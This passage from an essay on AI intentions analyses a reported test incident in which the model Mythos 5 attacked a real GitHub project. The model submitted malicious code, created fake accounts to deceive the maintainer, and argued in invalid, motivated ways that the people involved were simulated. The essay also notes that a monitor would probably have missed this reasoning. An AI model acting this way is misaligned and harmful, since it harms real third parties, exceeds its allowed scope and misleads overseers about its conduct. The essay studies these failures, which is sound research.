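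Here the model's explanation named the likely diagnosis, which had affected its answer, and removing that step changed the answer in a way that made medical sense. By the loose definition of Baum and colleagues, the diagnosis was the model's reason for its choice. Graff would still ask whether the model took the diagnosis to count in favour of asking about the woman's sight, and whether it was trying to achieve anything by asking. More detail about the features would answer him only if it showed a goal that the diagnosis served. A single reply gives little sign of a goal, because the model can produce it without overcoming an obstacle or changing its plan.

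## An AI agent that attacked a software project and the search for its reasons

Claude's choice of which symptom a doctor should ask about took a single reply, whereas in July 2026 a much stronger Claude model, Mythos 5, pursued one task through a series of failures and attacked a stranger's software project along the way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, a "capture the flag" exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. It had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

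Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) recounts the most serious run. After the methods the exercise allowed for failed, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that an unrelated project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, belonged to the network it had to break into. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer, who decides what code the project accepts, rejected it, Mythos 5 created fake accounts and used them to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended at its time limit. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

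Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it believed this, it meant to pressure the maintainer but did not mean to pressure a real stranger, much as Anscombe's man means to saw a plank but does not know that it is Smith's. At first AISI could not tell what the model had believed. In August its researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

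### Explanations that predict different things

The investigations that AISI and Anthropic published in October suggest several explanations of why Mythos 5 attacked the project, and each predicts something different:

- Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise and would not knowingly have attacked a stranger. Good evidence that the maintainer was real should then stop it.
- It never considered whether anyone would be hurt. A reminder should stop it, and its reasoning should not mention harm.
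- It accepted that the maintainer was real but cared more about the flag. Evidence should make no difference to the attack, and if someone asks, it should say that the attack would hurt a real person.
- It engaged in motivated reasoning, so that its pursuit of the flag influenced what it concluded about the maintainer. Evidence should have little effect on the attack, and its arguments should be poor and all point the same way.
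- It had built up momentum, treating its own earlier notes as proof that the plan was sound. A warning should work before the attack begins but not afterwards.

These explanations can be combined, and all of them assume that Mythos 5 was trying to complete its task. According to Infobae, Anthropic concluded that the model had no aims of its own and stayed focused on the exercise throughout.

### Replaying the attack with different notes

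Researchers can return a language model, unlike a person, to roughly the situation in which it made a decision, change the information it has, and see whether it makes the same decision. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited it and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet connection generated the responses to the model's actions, so those actions couldn't affect anyone.

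The researchers first removed misleading words from the summary, for example by changing "personas" to "people". They then added up to 16 edits stating, among other things, that the internet was live, that the maintainers were real people outside the exercise and that the attack would have real consequences. They ran the model 25 times with no edits, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits.

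The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked the model about the attack. With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. So it could draw the right conclusion from its notes when asked, but continued the attack when working from the same notes.

The researchers also added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack and to undo what the model had already done to the maintainers. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming given how clear the instructions were. But it stopped in the other 22, so it was evidently able to take in the contents of its notes, even though 16 edits about the facts had not changed its behavior.

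These results count heavily against the explanation that Mythos 5 simply made a mistake. If it had attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, it should have stopped once it had that evidence. The results are weaker evidence against the suggestion that it never considered the harm. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model may know a fact but not apply it to its task until a question brings it to mind, as someone who knows a friend is vegetarian may still put bacon in the soup and admit the mistake as soon as anyone asks. But the edited notes explicitly reminded the model that the attack would affect real people.

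The maintainer in the replays really was simulated. If Mythos 5 persisted because it had detected the simulator, its persistence would be weak evidence about the original attack. Detection is probably not the main explanation, because the model considered whether the responses might be fake in only 9 per cent of the runs.

### Arguments that all pointed the same way

When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said no and argued for this at length. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. It treated this as a sign that the maintainer was invented, although many human programmers have such files. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise must have a solution and that this must be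 it, which assumes what it was trying to prove. In 12 per cent, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial.

Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack therefore acceptable. Mythos 5 also produced more of these arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues take both findings as evidence of motivated reasoning. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers knew the maintainer was real and could easily have overlooked bad arguments for that conclusion. The comparison between models is less affected by this problem, because the researchers judged all the models by the same list.

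Their best evidence comes from the 25 runs with all 16 edits, in which they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. Its discoveries did not justify the change. Another model, which saw only the actions and their results, judged that they counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in 6 and supported a link in 1. This is what one would expect if attacking made Mythos 5 more inclined to find the attack acceptable. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments likewise found merits in a face because they thought they had chosen it.

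An outsider who read only the model's reasoning could easily be misled by such arguments. Anthropic had investigated an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 also attacked real targets. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that an automatic monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. A self-report can be unfaithful without concealing anything. The model may have acted because of the argument it wrote down, while something else explained why it found such a poor argument convincing.

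Anthropic's own replays suggest that momentum played a part too. According to Infobae, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from an earlier point in the run, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers first edited its notes to warn that it might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, it stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when they inserted evidence that the developers were real. However, Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, gives 13 per cent as the highest rate among three other models, so one of the two articles may have confused the figures. If Infobae is right, Mythos 5 did respond to evidence that the maintainer was real, but only before it began the attack. AISI's replays could not have shown this, because they all started after the attack had begun.

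### When an outcome is intended

None of this yet shows what Mythos 5 intended. Its actions were likely to harm and deceive the maintainer and to get the agent closer to the flag, but it need not have intended all of these outcomes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates intended outcomes from the rest. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too.

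Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route A gets the parcel there 90 per cent of the time and raises a cloud of dust. Route B gets it there 50 per cent of the time and raises none. A delivery is worth 10 to the robot and nothing else matters to it, so A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The robot takes A. To find out which of A's results it intended, we give each of them to B in turn:

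- If B were guaranteed to deliver the parcel whenever A would have, B would also be worth 9. The robot would have no reason to prefer A, so it intended the delivery.
- If B were guaranteed to raise the same dust, B would still be worth only 5. The robot would still prefer A, so it did not intend the dust.

Guaranteeing B both the deliveries and the dust would also bring it up to 9. Ward and colleagues therefore count outcomes as intended only if they belong to the smallest set that makes the other action as good, which excludes the dust. That set may still contain several outcomes. In one of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not the newsletter the charity sends her afterwards.

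The definition also counts the steps of a plan as intended. If Mythos 5 wanted only the flag, it still intended to get the malicious code accepted, because it would not have used the fake accounts if the maintainer had been going to accept the code anyway. It also intended the maintainer to believe that independent people had vouched for the code, since the accounts were supposed to work by creating that belief. In that case, the harm to the maintainer was a side effect, because guaranteeing the same harm while Mythos 5 kept to the permitted methods would have brought it no closer to the flag. The poisoning was likewise a side effect for Anscombe's man who was only doing his job. A side effect can still be a serious wrong, especially if the agent foresees it.

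An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him by running him over, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. If Mythos 5 was sure that the maintainer was simulated, it intended to deceive the maintainer but did not intend to deceive a real person.

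### Finding an intention from behaviour

Researchers usually can't look up what a model values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that relies on behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent then acts differently. In one of their examples, a program had learned to play a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the program still headed for the far end. Anyone who had watched it in training would have wrongly concluded that it was after the coin.

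They tried the same method on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple. GPT-4 therefore intended to get the user to say "banana", not "apple".

One of their examples shows how the method can fail. GPT-4 translated a set of instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. If the definition is applied mechanically, it implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would learn how to make explosives. It is much more likely that GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. The researchers had meant the sentence to guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive, but it also changed the request.

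The same difficulty applies to the note that said the maintainers were real and ordered Mythos 5 not to attack. Since 16 edits about the facts had not stopped the attack, the order probably did, but this doesn't show that the model cared about the people the order protected. It may have cared about following instructions, or no longer treated attacking as part of completing the task.

A closer application of the definition would give Mythos 5 the flag, or an easy permitted way to get it, and check whether it dropped the attack. The model turned to the project only after the permitted methods had failed, which is some indirect evidence that it would. But one result from the replays seems to point the other way. In one of the 16 edits, the model was told that the attack could not lead to the flag, because nothing in the test network used the project's software. If the model was attacking only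 to get the flag, it should have stopped, but it continued.

The test assumes that the agent believes what the experimenter tells it, so it can show that Mythos 5 was not after the flag only if Mythos 5 believed the note. It seems that it often did not, because as these attacks went on, it increasingly said that attacking would help it complete the exercise. Ward and colleagues similarly assume that the observer and the agent see the situation the same way. They also prove that the two versions of their definition agree for any agent that always adapts to a change in the best way and changes course only when it gains by doing so. Mythos 5 did not adapt like that, so the proof does not show that the two versions agree in its case.

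### The same conduct from different goals and beliefs

Like Henry's decision to put on galoshes, the delivery robot's choice of route can fit several combinations of beliefs and aims. Suppose there is a house beside route A. The robot assigns probability *p* to someone being home, and it subtracts *h* from a route's value if taking it would cover a person in dust. Route A is now worth 9 − *ph* and route B is still worth 5, so the robot takes A whenever *ph* is less than 4.

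A considerate robot, with an *h* of 30, will take route A if it thinks the house is almost certainly empty. With a *p* of 0.1, A is worth 9 − 3 = 6. An inconsiderate robot, with an *h* of 3, will take A even if it is certain that someone is at home, because A is still worth 6. An observer who sees either robot take A learns that *ph* is less than 4, but can't tell whether the robot is wrong about the house or doesn't much care who is in it.

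Telling both robots that someone is at home should make them behave differently. If they believe it, *p* becomes 1 for both. Route A is then worth −21 to the considerate robot, which switches to B, while the inconsiderate one keeps taking A. Mythos 5's notes were edited for the same reason, and Mythos 5 behaved like the inconsiderate robot. But a considerate robot would also keep taking A if it didn't believe what it was told and its *p* stayed below 4/30, or about 0.13.

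Asking the robot whether anyone is at home seems to close this gap, because its answer is evidence of *p* that doesn't depend on its route. Mythos 5 often answered that the attack would harm a real person, which suggests a high *p* and therefore a low *h*. On this reading, it knew what it was doing to the maintainer and cared more about the flag. Five of the six other models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked when they said that attacking would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and conduct in just three of the seven models, including Mythos 5.

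The calculation also assumes that the *p* behind Mythos 5's answers is the *p* behind its actions, and its answers changed as it attacked. If pursuing the flag was lowering its estimate that the maintainer was real, then its beliefs depended on its goals, and an experiment can't measure either by assuming the other is fixed. Human self-deception raises the same problem. Davidson's nephew persuades himself that he acted out of pity because acting out of greed would trouble him. If it didn't trouble him, he would have no need to deceive himself. By that reasoning, Mythos 5's bad arguments might be a sign that it gave some weight to not harming a real person. They might equally come from a habit of writing justifications that it picked up in training and that had little effect on what it did.

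### Whether a model has intentions to find

Ward and colleagues note that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan has warned against describing models with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". They reply that a definition people can test by experiment makes such words precise enough to use. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the words are vague. But as they acknowledge, anything that adapts when its surroundings change may count as having intentions under their behavioural definition. A thermostat might qualify, since it stops heating a room that somebody else has already warmed.

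Mythos 5 gave much better evidence of having a goal than a thermostat or the model that refused Elena a loan. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran it through 100 simulated exercises, each with an unrelated outsider it could attack. It tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8 per cent or less for six other models. When Mythos 5 held back, it usually gave a practical obstacle as its main reason, whereas a model called Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. By List's standard, a system that pursues an end by different means, and gives up when it can't find any, is a strong candidate for agency.

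It is harder to say what Mythos 5 believed. We expect a person's beliefs to show in both what they say and what they do. When the two conflict, as they do in Huck Finn, we can look at the rest of the person's life to decide which to trust. Mythos 5 said one thing when researchers questioned it and acted on another while working, and neither is obviously what it really thought. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training to behave well may have carried over better to answering questions than to long and difficult tasks. If so, there may be no single answer to whether it believed the maintainer was real.

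If Mythos 5 had a motivating reason, it was most likely that the attack might lead to the flag. That consideration appears in its reasoning and fits the course of the original attack, and the investigators could identify it without relying on the model's own account. They know much less about why the fact that the maintainer was a real person didn't stop the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to check this. Even if they are right, the training would be only an explanatory reason, because nothing suggests that Mythos 5 treated how Anthropic had trained it as a reason to attack the project.

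Researchers with access to the network could look for activity that represents the maintainer as a real person, much as Lindsey and colleagues looked for activity that represents pre-eclampsia. If they found it when the model answered questions but not when it attacked, the model was probably not using its ability to work out that the maintainer was a real person. If they also found it during the attack, and strengthening it did not change the model's behavior, indifference would be the better explanation.
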